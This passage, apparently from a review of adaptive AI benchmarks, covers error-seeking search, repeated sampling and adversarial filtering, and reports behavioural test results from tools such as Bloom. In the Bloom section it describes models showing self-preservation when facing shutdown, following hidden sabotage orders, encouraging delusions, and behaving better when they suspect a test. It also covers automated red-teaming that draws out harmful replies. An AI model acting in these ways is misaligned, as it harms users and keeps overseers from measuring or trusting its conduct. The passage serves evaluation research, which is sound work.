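| DyVal 2, Benchmark Self-Evolving | Choice of rewriting operations | Seed question, with checks by models | No |
| DRE-Bench | Distance, angle, number of steps | Computed by a solver program | No |
| DyReMe | Traps and patient's style | Seed case's diagnosis | No |
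| ATAD | Rewriting after each success | Language model | Yes |
| AutoBencher | Choice of topic | Reference article or code | Yes |

The main advantage of generation by rule is that a program computes the answer keys, because a search for questions that a model fails also collects questions with wrong keys. The key to a DyVal or DRE-Bench item is right unless the program has a bug, and a bug would usually affect many items in the same way, which makes it easier to notice. The wording of an item can still be unclear.

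Model-written questions cover a much wider range of subjects than rule-generated ones. A test built from a graph of operations does not cover the Permian extinction or the rules of a merger agreement, so it cannot find a model's weaknesses there.

More realistic questions tend to have less certain answers. DyVal's questions are correct but stilted. DARG uses a language model to make its questions sound natural, and then needs another model to check the result. DyReMe's questions are the closest to what a person might ask, but its answer keys are the least certain among the systems that build on existing answers. Stilted wording does little harm in a test of whether a model can follow long chains of operations, but a test of a medical chatbot needs to include lay wording and patients' mistaken beliefs.

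### From a setting to a search

A rule-based generator becomes adaptive when a search chooses its settings. The generator stays the same, but the target's error rate on one combination of settings, such as arithmetic at depth 4 and width 2, influences which combination the search tries next. The resulting weakness profile consists of exact settings, which leave no dispute about which new items fit it, unlike a description such as "incorporates hypothetical scenarios".

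QuickScope does this with DyVal, and Lundy and colleagues show that the outcome depends heavily on what the search rewards. They ran it on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2026, once to maximise the plain error rate and once to maximise

error rate / log₂(width^depth)

which favours failures on small trees. At width 2, the divisor is simply the depth. A 50% error rate at depth 2 scores 0.25, while complete failure at depth 10 scores only 0.10.

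Of the 100 hardest settings by plain error rate, 76% had a depth of 7 to 10. Of the 100 hardest by the weighted measure, 89% had a depth of 2 or 3, and only six settings appeared on both lists. The plain search mostly confirmed that long problems are hard, while the weighted search found short problems that the model nearly always failed, with an average error rate of 91% over the top ten settings.

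That figure is surprising and needs checking. The weighted scores of these settings average about 0.46, which implies a divisor close to 2, the value for the smallest trees. It would be strange for a 2026 model to fail nine times out of ten on a problem with a couple of numbers and one operation. The cause may be extra links that make the problems harder than their depth suggests, unclear wording, or the strict tolerance for rounding. Finding out requires reading a few of the failed items, since drawing more would only confirm that the failures recur.

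A search can also find only the weaknesses that the settings describe. In DRE-Bench, Claude 3.7 solved 95% of the puzzles in which objects move down and 44% of those in which they move right, while o1-mini solved 34% for down and 57.5% for right. A search could find this difference because the annotators had made direction one of the variables. If they had varied only the distance, each model's score would have combined both directions and hidden the difference.

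## Generated tests of behaviour: looking for unwanted conduct instead of wrong answers

Developers may also want to know whether a model is *sycophantic* (agrees with users in order to please them), helps with harmful requests or misleads customers. A generator can write tests for such behaviour, but the items are situations or whole conversations, and they have no answer key that a program could compute, as it can for a tree of sums. Instead, a judge reads the target's replies and decides whether the unwanted behaviour occurred. The result is a rate, the share of conversations in which the judge found the behaviour.

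The judge's mistakes distort these results much as wrong answer keys distort other tests, especially when the behaviour is rare. If 20 of 1,000 conversations contain the behaviour, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will flag 18 real cases and about 29 false ones. The measured rate would be 4.7% instead of 2%, and more than half of the flagged conversations would not contain the behaviour.

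The rate also depends on which situations the generator chooses. A model that never flatters people who ask about tax law may constantly flatter people who share their poetry, so the choice of subject can change the rate a lot.

### One model questions another

In an early large-scale attempt at the AI company DeepMind, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on a model called Gopher, using questions that Gopher itself generated. Prompted with the beginning of a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher wrote 500,000 questions. A smaller model trained to detect offensive language flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies.

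Perez and colleagues then used those failures to write harder questions. The most effective method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the generator for drawing out offensive replies and raised the rate of such replies above 40%. But the generator mostly produced versions of one successful question, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A stronger penalty for drifting from the original generator produced questions about as hard and varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

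The 3.7% applies to small talk that Gopher generated, and the 40% to questions that the search favoured because they drew offensive replies, so neither figure shows how often the chatbot would offend real users.

In December 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a model write large static tests of traits such as sycophancy.

Li and colleagues made safety tests adaptive by using AutoBencher's search loop. They replaced its salience rule with a requirement that the topic be harmful. The generator needed no reference articles, because the right response to a harmful request is always to decline. On average, the 17 models tested failed to decline 38% of the resulting requests, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, which are both human-made.

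Li and colleagues report a gain of 20 points, which matches the average of the gains over XSTest and HarmBench. The 10-point gain over HarmBench is more informative, because XSTest is mainly designed to catch models that refuse too readily, which makes it an easy baseline. People judged 98.4% of the generated requests harmful, so the gain probably doesn't come from harmless requests that the models were right to answer. However, the formula counts every reply other than a refusal as a failure, even a vague or useless one.

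### Bloom, stage by stage

Refusals are relatively easy to recognise. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic for testing behaviours that are harder to pin down. A researcher writes a *seed file* with a description of the behaviour, any example conversations, the choice of models and settings such as conversation length. The tool then runs in four stages.

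*Understanding.* Suppose the behaviour is delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. A model reads the description and examples, then writes a fuller account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters. The later stages use this account.

During ideation, a model invents scenarios, such as one in which a user believes they have a telepathic bond with a pet. Each scenario specifies the situation, the user, the target's standing instructions and any tools it can use. A diversity setting controls what share of the scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each.

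During rollout, a model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and making up the output of any tools. It continues until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches the turn limit.

A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. The judge can also rate other qualities, such as how realistic the conversation was. Another model writes a report on the whole set of conversations.

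Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage.

| Behaviour | What the target faces | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional sycophancy | A user with fantastical or psychotic beliefs | Five turns |
| Instructed sabotage | A routine task and an explicit order to pursue a hidden harmful goal | 15 turns |
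| Self-preservation | A simulated workplace where it may be shut down or replaced | Five turns |
| Self-preferential bias | A choice between similar options, one of them labelled as its own | One turn |

According to the charts that Anthropic published with the tool, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on delusional sycophancy and sabotage, 10% on self-preservation and 43% on self-preferential bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on delusional sycophancy and 87% on self-preservation. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, scored only 2% on delusional sycophancy but between 42% and 74% on the other three behaviours, so a low rate on one behaviour doesn't reliably predict low rates on the others.

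The Claude models did best overall on a test that Anthropic designed and a Claude model ran. Simple favouritism doesn't seem to explain this, because Claude Opus 4.1 gave itself 85% on self-preservation. The target is ordered to cause harm in the sabotage test, so the sabotage rates measure whether it can and will follow those orders, not whether it would sabotage anything on its own initiative.

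### Checks against people and against models built to misbehave

Nobody knows how often a model encourages delusions, so Bloom's results can't be compared with the true rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked the judge and the whole pipeline separately.

To test the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Opus agreed with the human scores most consistently at the top and bottom of the scale, which is reassuring for a measure that depends on a cut-off. They acknowledge that they refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped those models.

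With 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be between about 0.74 and 0.93. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, about three per behaviour, so the judge could be poor at one of them without much effect on the overall correlation.

To check the Bloom pipeline, the researchers gave a Claude model secret instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as treating objects as if they had moral worth. For each quirk, they ran Bloom on the instructed version and the ordinary one, and the judge could not see the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

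This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency when given an accurate description of it. But the researchers used the same description to instruct the quirky model and to seed the test, and no tester has such a description for a behaviour that emerged in training. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether Bloom can tell a 10% tendency from a 20% one.

### Why a score needs its seed file

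Gupta and colleagues say that anyone who reports a Bloom score should cite the seed file with it. A result such as "sycophancy, 30%" can't be interpreted without the behaviour description, the turn limit and the models that ran the test, all of which are in the file. The file therefore serves the same purpose as the published list of items for a static benchmark.

In their own experiments, the choice of model to play the user affected how clearly one quirk showed up. The quirk made the target more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The quirky and ordinary versions differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when other models did. Someone who had tested only with GPT-5 as the user might have concluded that the quirk barely existed.

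Settings can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models on self-preferential bias and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluator reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three shifted considerably. Anthropic's announcement calls the rankings "largely consistent", which holds only for Sonnet 4.5.

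Researchers may also choose the tester for its success in drawing out unwanted behaviours. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of behavioural tests that take account of culture, compared seven models in the role of the user on cost and on how strongly they drew out the behaviours, then chose a cheap model that came close to the best. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it will tend to give higher failure rates than an average tester would.

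The scenarios generated from a seed file differ from run to run. The file also specifies particular models, so a rerun may become impossible if a company withdraws one of them.

### How far Bloom adapts to its target

Bloom adapts only within a conversation. The model playing the user reacts to each reply, but the ideation model writes all the scenarios beforehand, so a failure in one doesn't affect the next. In this respect Bloom is closer to a dynamic benchmark than to AutoBencher. Anthropic's companion tool Petri is more exploratory, since it can rewind a conversation and try another approach. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

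Skapars and Manino (2026) argue in *BLOOM-WILT* that Bloom's lack of adaptation keeps its success rate low. They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for one harmful behaviour in 100 fixed scenarios and converted the judge's average score to a percentage. The score was 23.5% with one conversation per scenario and 51.0% when they held eight per scenario and kept the highest-scoring one. With the same computing budget, it reached 66.2% when the tester could revise its strategy after seeing the scores of earlier attempts.

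Nearly two thirds of the total increase came from keeping the worst of eight attempts, which involves no learning. If a scenario triggers a behaviour 10% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will show it 57% of the time. The 23.5% is therefore closer to the model's usual behaviour in these scenarios, and the 66.2% is closer to what a persistent tester can get it to do. A developer looking for examples to train against would want the second figure to be high, but publishing it as the frequency of the behaviour would be a mistake.

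### PQR: failures that a real customer could cause

A search that rewards only failures can drift away from what people say. *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes realism part of the search. It looks for questions that a shopping assistant answers unhelpfully. The assistant is built on the small model Qwen3-8B and answers questions about 100 vacuum cleaners, sofas, televisions and packs of nappies.

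PQR alternates between rewriting individual questions and rewriting the instructions that produce them. It rewrites questions by adding typing errors, swapping words or adopting a persona, and keeps the versions that lead to the worst answers. It rewrites the instructions using feedback about which features caused failures and which made a question sound artificial.

In the paper's example, the generator first writes a question about how many audio inputs a television has. After the instructions change, the question also covers whether a 3.5mm cable will work. A final rewrite adds spelling mistakes, and the assistant gives the number of inputs but doesn't address the cable. The final question is so garbled that its wording may partly explain the omission.

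Lu and colleagues compared PQR with two methods for improving prompts (GEPA and ACE) and two for attacking models (TAP and PAIR), all adapted to the same task. They also searched for unsafe replies. Models rated realism from 1 to 5.

| Method | Unhelpful replies | Realism | Unsafe replies | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 45.6% | 3.81 | 7.1% | 1.87 |
| ACE | 39.6% | 2.66 | 2.3% | 2.73 |
| TAP | 33.4% | 2.31 | 8.1% | 2.28 |
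| PAIR | 31.6% | 1.83 | 22.8% | 1.74 |
| PQR | 56.3% | 3.66 | 18.2% | 4.36 |
| Real shoppers' questions | Not reported | 4.51 | Not reported | 4.61 |

The paper's claim of "23% - 78% more" unhelpful replies is a relative increase over the other methods, equivalent to 11 to 25 percentage points. Three specialists who had worked on shopping assistants rated PQR's questions the most realistic of the generated ones, at 2.50 out of 3, compared with 2.69 for real shoppers' questions.

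The most important missing figure is the assistant's failure rate on the real shoppers' questions. If it was already 50%, a sample of ordinary questions would have shown most of what the search found.

PQR may also have learned to exploit the scoring rules. The rules count an answer as unhelpful if it says a detail is missing and offers no alternative, and one instruction that PQR evolved calls for "an ambiguity or a likely-missing detail". Shoppers do ask about things a product page leaves out, so the failure is real, but incomplete product data may be part of the cause. The judges are another source of doubt, since they agreed with the human experts on only 23 of 30 answers.

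### Realism as an objective

The search for unsafe replies shows most clearly why a search must also aim for realistic questions. PAIR found the most failures, at 22.8%, but its questions scored 1.74 for realism, and a shop's customers would rarely type anything like them. PQR found slightly fewer failures, using questions that a shopper could plausibly ask. Lu and colleagues observe that it usually takes unnatural questions to provoke unsafe replies, so a search without a realism rule will drift towards conduct that customers would hardly ever see.

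Unrealistic scenarios can also hide bad conduct, because the target may recognise a test. Gupta and colleagues examined 150 short conversations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for self-preferential bias. The model showed less bias when the judge considered the conversation unrealistic or when the model seemed aware of the test. Removing these conversations raised the elicitation rate slightly.

In the main results, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly indicated that they suspected a test. The three Claude models also had elicitation rates at or near 0% for sycophancy and sabotage, but these rates can't show whether the models are better behaved in general or only when they suspect a test. Suspecting a test doesn't guarantee good conduct, though, since Grok 4 had rates of 43% to 70% on all four behaviours.

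Bloom can filter out unrealistic conversations afterwards, while PQR avoids them during the search. Both use models to judge realism, and a strong target may notice signs of an artificial conversation that the judge misses. People reviewed every machine-written scenario before it was included in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a behavioural test that draws partly on Bloom. The scenarios still received only a moderate plausibility score of 3.86, which the paper attributes to deliberate attempts to break the models' rules.

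A realistic scenario can still be rare. Suppose a model encourages delusions in 40% of realistic scenarios about delusional users, and one conversation in 10,000 involves such a user. The behaviour then occurs in one conversation in 25,000, or 400 times a day for a chatbot with ten million daily conversations. Bloom can estimate the 40%, but how often such conversations occur has to come from records of how people use the chatbot.

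## Repeated sampling: separating reliable failures from chance failures

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that companies selling access to models seldom guarantee that users can fix the random choices. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times each on 28 particle-physics software tasks. The average scores hardly moved, but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs switched between pass and fail at least once.

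A search for failures keeps the worst results, some of which are bad only by chance. In an invented example, a benchmark has 1,000 templates, and the target model has a 20% error rate on every one. A search tries each template five times and lists those that failed at least four times. The chance of that is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7%, so the list will contain about seven templates that seem to have error rates of 80% or 100%. On new questions, their error rates will all return to about 20%. This is called *regression to the mean*. Results picked for being extreme are partly due to chance, so new results tend to be less extreme.

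Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 templates really are hard, with an error rate of 90%. The search will find about nine of them, along with the same seven false ones, so more than 40% of its discoveries will be false. This share rises as real weaknesses become rarer. If only one template is hard, about seven out of eight discoveries will be false.

A stricter filter helps less than it seems to. Even the five-out-of-five rule that Fu and colleagues used keeps one in 32 of the problems that a model fails half the time, so about 31 of 1,000 such problems would look as if the model always fails them.

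### Testing the finds again

In the invented example, the search used 5,000 calls and produced about 16 suspects, so retesting each on ten new questions would add only about 160 calls. A template with a 20% error rate fails six or more of the ten less than 1% of the time, while one with a 90% error rate almost always does.

The second estimate should exclude the answers that put the template on the list. If a template fails four of its first five questions and two of the next ten, its pooled error rate is 40%, twice the 20% rate on the later questions. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to prompt tuning. They fix the shortlist of candidates when the search ends, then repeatedly split a separate pool of items, using one part to weigh the candidates and the other to measure them.

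Leaderboards have the same problem with both their highest and lowest scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average, and a statistical correction reduced this to 0.73. The lowest scores tend to be too low for the same reason, which affects a search for weak topics or templates because it selects the lowest scores. For closely matched candidates, the distortion shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

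Regression to the mean can also make a repair look successful. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model trained on problems it had proposed itself and seemed to improve after one round. But the exam items had been selected using the untrained model's answers. On 2,340 new items chosen without looking at those answers, the share it solved went from 8.3% to 8.7%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Its score rose 3.8 points on the items it had previously missed and fell 37.1 points on the much smaller group it had previously solved. A developer who retests a model only on its old failures sees only the improvement. Later rounds did bring real gains, and the share solved reached 16.7% after the third.

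A search should also have a control that gets the same number of tries. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) presents MASTER, a program that rewrites mathematics questions until a model fails. In the control, the model answered the original questions as many times as it had answered during the search. Repeated attempts alone raised the failure rate, and MASTER raised it further. The failures mostly recurred when the researchers ran each rewritten question five more times.

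### How QuickScope spends its calls

QuickScope decides after each batch of answers which templates to test next. Testing every template equally and then rechecking the worst wastes most of the first round on easy templates. QuickScope adapts COUP, an algorithm that Graham and Leyton-Brown (2024) developed for choosing the settings of other programs in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces*.

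QuickScope keeps the error rate so far for every template it has tried, along with two *confidence bounds*, the lowest and highest true error rates plausible given the answers. The table shows invented results with ordinary 95% ranges, which are narrower than the ones QuickScope uses.

| Template | Failures | Error rate so far | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79–96% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38–96% |
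| C | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11–33% |

QuickScope tests the template with the highest error rate so far (A) and the one with the highest upper bound among the rest (B). It doesn't test C, because even the upper end of C's range is not high. Graham and Leyton-Brown contrast this with older methods that keep testing a poor candidate until they can formally rule it out. If B fails only two of its next ten questions, its range drops to 20–64%, and an untried template, whose upper bound is 100%, becomes a better candidate to test.

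*Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) introduced this pairing into COUP, along with a rule for adding candidates that compares how much the search could still gain from the known candidates with how much it might gain from new ones. QuickScope picks about half of its new templates at random. A statistical model proposes the rest, based on which features have been associated with failures so far. The random templates allow the search to sample regions that the statistical model wrongly predicts to be easy.

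When a template's lower bound passes a threshold such as 90%, QuickScope *certifies* it as hard and stops testing it, which frees calls for other templates. If a template's true error rate were 90%, the chance of m failures in a row would be 0.9ᵐ, which falls below 1% at m = 44. So 44 failures in a row would be enough for a single template checked once. But QuickScope tracks many templates and updates their bounds continually, so the bounds must hold for all of them throughout the search. It therefore divides the 1% by 26.71 × n² × m², where n is the number of templates it is tracking. With 100 templates, certification takes about 270 failures in a row. With COUP's earlier, looser type of bound, it would have taken well over 1,000.

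Lundy and colleagues also offer *adaptive certification* for users who don't know which threshold to choose. Certified templates stay in the search, and the threshold rises as their number grows.

A separate option lowers the priority of templates that resemble those already certified. The statistical model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that sort templates by their features. Two templates count as similar if many trees put them in the same final group.

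QuickScope counts timeouts and unreadable answers as correct so that it doesn't target formatting errors. This makes the reported error rates conservative, but QuickScope can miss a template on which the model never produces a usable answer. Unreadable answers were rare on some tests but made up 9.3% of GPT-5 mini's answers on grid puzzles.

### The comparison with uniform sampling

Lundy and colleagues ran QuickScope on three dynamic benchmarks with a budget of 20,000 calls per run. They compared it with uniform sampling, which spreads the same budget evenly. They then re-evaluated each method's top templates until each had at least 200 answers.

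| Benchmark | Questions | Templates | Calls per template under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyVal | Arithmetic and logic built from graphs | 4,440 | 4 or 5 |
| Grid Reasoning | Shortest paths and largest islands on a grid | Over 2.3 million | Usually 1 or none |
| STEER-ME | Multiple-choice microeconomics | 303 | About 66 |

With GPT-5.4 nano as the target, QuickScope's top ten templates on DyVal and Grid Reasoning averaged error rates above 99% on re-evaluation, while the top ten from uniform sampling averaged below 98%. The gap was wider with GPT-5 mini. On Grid Reasoning, QuickScope's top ten averaged 99% and uniform sampling's averaged 95.1%, falling to 93.0% over its top 50. Even the easiest template on QuickScope's list tended to be about as hard as the average one on the uniform list.

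QuickScope reduced false positives, but on these benchmarks there were few to remove. Uniform sampling rarely tried a Grid Reasoning template more than once, yet on re-evaluation the model still failed the templates it ranked highest more than nine times out of ten. This suggests the model nearly always fails many of the benchmark's templates, so a single failure is already informative. QuickScope should have a much larger advantage where hard templates are rare, as in the invented case of ten among 1,000, but these experiments didn't test that.

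The re-evaluation may also depend partly on the search. If the 200 answers include those from the search, a template certified at 90% would already have had enough answers, and the re-evaluation would have added none. This would matter little for accuracy, since chance has little effect on an error rate measured over a few hundred answers. On DyVal and Grid Reasoning, the re-evaluated error rates of all the top 100 templates fell within their original bounds.

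On Grid Reasoning, certification widened the ranges for the top ten templates by 8.1% on average and narrowed those for ranks 11 to 100 by 20%. This trade-off suits someone who wants a long list of hard templates and doesn't care whether one fails 95% or 98% of the time.

### Reliable failures of different kinds

Failures can recur reliably and still point a developer in different directions. The two DyVal searches had only six of their top 100 templates in common. One maximised the plain error rate and the other maximised *complexity-weighted error*, which favours failures on small problems. The weighted search's templates were still nearly as difficult by the plain measure, with the model failing 91.1% of the time on its top ten, compared with 99.4% for the plain search. On the weighted measure, the plain search's top ten scored 0.11, less than a quarter of the weighted search's score.

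The repeat with GPT-5 mini produced nearly the same split, with eight templates in common out of 95. That confirms the effect of the objective, but the short problems found by the weighted search may be peculiar in a way that causes both models to fail, as the two come from the same company.

The penalty for near-duplicates involves a similar choice. At an 80% threshold on DyVal, QuickScope certified 81 templates without the penalty, all of them arithmetic, and 46 with it, including six linear equations. On Grid Reasoning, the penalty reduced the number of templates from 87 to 51 and spread them over a wider range of grids. The 41 extra arithmetic templates found without the penalty probably add little to a weakness profile, because they are likely to be variations on one weakness. The larger set would still be useful to someone collecting training examples.

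### Failures that an average conceals

Too few tries can also miss real failures. A model that fails on a prompt 2% of the time will pass five tries in a row about 90% of the time. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five tries per prompt, 7.50% of the replies were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe reply. With 150 tries, the rate was almost the same, at 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply roughly doubled to 1,554.

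Among the prompts with no failures in the first five tries, 16% failed later. Some of these later failures may be mistakes by the automatic judge, which agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 replies. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that produce only safe replies will have at least one flag after 150 tries.

The hidden failures were partly predictable, however. Using only the results of the first five tries, Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts that hadn't failed by how likely each seemed to fail. The top tenth of that ranking contained about a quarter of the hidden failures. Looking for prompts similar in meaning to known failures worked almost as well, which is some evidence that similar prompts tend to fail together.

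Averages over a template can also hide failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one such version, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The researchers counted a failure only when a majority vote over repeated answers was wrong. As they added answers to the vote, random errors dropped out and the failures became more concentrated on a few values.

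If a model has a 20% error rate on a template, it may fail each question one time in five, or it may always fail the same fifth of the questions. Repeating each question with the same numbers distinguishes the two cases. QuickScope instead draws new numbers for each try and averages the results, so it would treat both templates as fairly easy, although only the second contains a reliable failure.

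Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculates that on a coding benchmark, rerunning the same problems could narrow the uncertainty in a model's overall score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. The remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of problems, so only adding new problems can reduce it.

Kim and colleagues also show that a search for failures need not distort the score. Their program draws failure-prone values more often, then weights each result to cancel the extra draws. If it draws 2/7 five times as often as a uniform test would, each failure on 2/7 counts as one fifth of a failure. This estimates the failure rate over all versions, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer calls than uniform sampling. The correction requires the probability of drawing each question, which a language model that invents new topics doesn't provide.

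### Multiple choice, where guessing sets the bar

A model that guesses among four options fails 75% of the time, so Lundy and colleagues lowered the certification threshold from 90% to 70% for STEER-ME. Error rates near 75% are also harder to estimate precisely than those near 99%. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so it is about 0.19 at 75% and 0.01 at 99%. Bounds of the same width therefore require nearly 20 times as many answers at 75%.

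Because of this, the search will probably certify few templates on which the model is guessing. By the formula for the bounds, a template with a true error rate of 75% would need roughly 6,000 answers, nearly a third of the budget, before its lower bound reached 70%. A template with a true error rate of 88% would need about 340.

Random guessing on four-option questions gives an error rate of 75%, so if a model gets 88% wrong, something is drawing it to wrong options. GPT-5 mini's top ten STEER-ME templates had average error rates of 88–90% whichever search method found them. Lundy and colleagues call this consistent with the noise in four-option questions. Noise could explain why the methods got similar results, but not why all of them were so far above 75%.

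Scores below chance also carry exploitable information. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) replaced the wrong options in a set of legal questions with the correct answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the options alone fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. The paper calls the new set just as exploitable as the old one, since anyone who knows which options the model favours can avoid them. Lundy and colleagues likewise suggest that users may care most about templates close to chance, where the model seems to get nothing useful from the question. QuickScope can't yet search for those, because it is built to find only the highest error rates.

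### Reliable failures on faulty questions

If a template's answer key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will fail it every time. QuickScope would certify an error rate of at least 90% for this broken template after about 270 answers, but would need about 1,900 for a very hard template with a true error rate of 95%.

Confusing wording can have a similar effect. One of Kim and colleagues' problems gives the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water as 15 to 1, and a total of 736 teaspoons and cups. The expected answer of 690 treats the two units as interchangeable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly tried to convert cups into teaspoons, and 86% of its failures on this template came from versions in which the water term of the ratio was 1. The conversion it used was wrong, but the wording encourages one. Sampling another 200 answers would only narrow the bounds on the failure rate,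 because every version of the template adds teaspoons to cups.

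## Changing the filter model: bias against the model a test was built to defeat

Repeated sampling can show that a model reliably fails an item, but not whether other models would fail it too. A test built from one model's failures is more biased against that model when other models fail fewer of the same items. Researchers have studied this bias mainly by changing the *filter model*, the model whose failures decide which items stay in a test.

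### Why the filter model comes last

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are independent, so B is equally likely to fail an item whether or not A failed it. A test builder keeps only the 200 items that A failed. A now scores 0% and B scores 80%, although the two models are equally good. If the builder had filtered with B, the scores would be reversed.

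In practice, models' errors overlap, partly because some items are hard for every model. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of A and B, B's accuracy on the 200 items is 0.8 × (1 − ρ).

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Items that both fail | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 160 | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 200 | 0% | 0% |

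The gap shrinks as the errors overlap more, but A can never do better than tie for last place.

The choice of filter can also distort comparisons between other models. Suppose a weaker model, C, gets 60% of the 1,000 items right and its errors are unrelated to A's. C will score about 60% on the 200 items. If the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, B will score 40% and rank below C, even though B is the better model.

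### Removing the items a model finds easy

*Adversarial filtering* uses a model to make an existing set of items harder. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for questions that give the start of a video caption and four possible endings. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. A program then trained simple classifiers to recognise the real ending by its style, such as its length and choice of words, and replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers easily identified. After many rounds, the classifiers did little better than guessing. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models scored below 60%.

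Google's language model BERT soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when they showed it only the endings, without the caption. The wrong endings still had a recognisable style, which the filter had not removed because its simpler classifiers had missed it.

HellaSwag itself used a better model to write the endings and BERT-Large as the filter. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the result, against 95.6% for people, but still beat every other model tested. This is an exception to the toy case, probably because of how the dataset was built. The program replaced wrong endings instead of collecting questions that one fixed model had failed, and it retrained BERT from its starting point in every round. People also removed wrong endings that seemed realistic, which made the video-caption questions much easier for BERT.

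*AFLite* (lightweight adversarial filtering) removes whole items. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) developed it in *WinoGrande* for fill-in-the-blank questions modelled on an older puzzle, in which the reader must work out whether "it" refers to a trophy or a suitcase. They started with about 53,000 questions that people had checked.

1. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type as BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those.
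2. RoBERTa converted each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding.
3. A program drew 10,000 questions at random and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the answer from the embedding. It repeated this 64 times with different random draws.
4. Each classifier predicted the answers to the questions outside its own draw. A question's score is the share of these predictions that were right.
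5. The program removed the 500 highest-scoring questions, provided they scored at least 0.75, and went back to step 3. It stopped when fewer than 500 qualified.

For example, if 40 of the 50 classifiers that had not trained on a question answered it correctly, the question would score 0.8 and be a candidate for removal. After the last round, 12,282 questions remained.

AFLite flags questions whose answers a crude method can predict from RoBERTa's embeddings, because that suggests a shortcut. It does this regardless of whether RoBERTa answers them correctly. One flagged question concerns a monkey that played with balls and ignored blocks because he found them "exciting". A program can solve this by matching a positive word to the thing the monkey liked. The choice of filter model still matters, because a different model's embeddings would expose different shortcuts.

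The best model in 2019 scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, and people scored 94%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), so questions that were hard for models in 2019 did not stay as hard for later ones.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) ran AFLite on SNLI with three different filter models. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

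| Filter model | BERT's accuracy | RoBERTa's accuracy | RoBERTa's lead | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 points | 88.1% |
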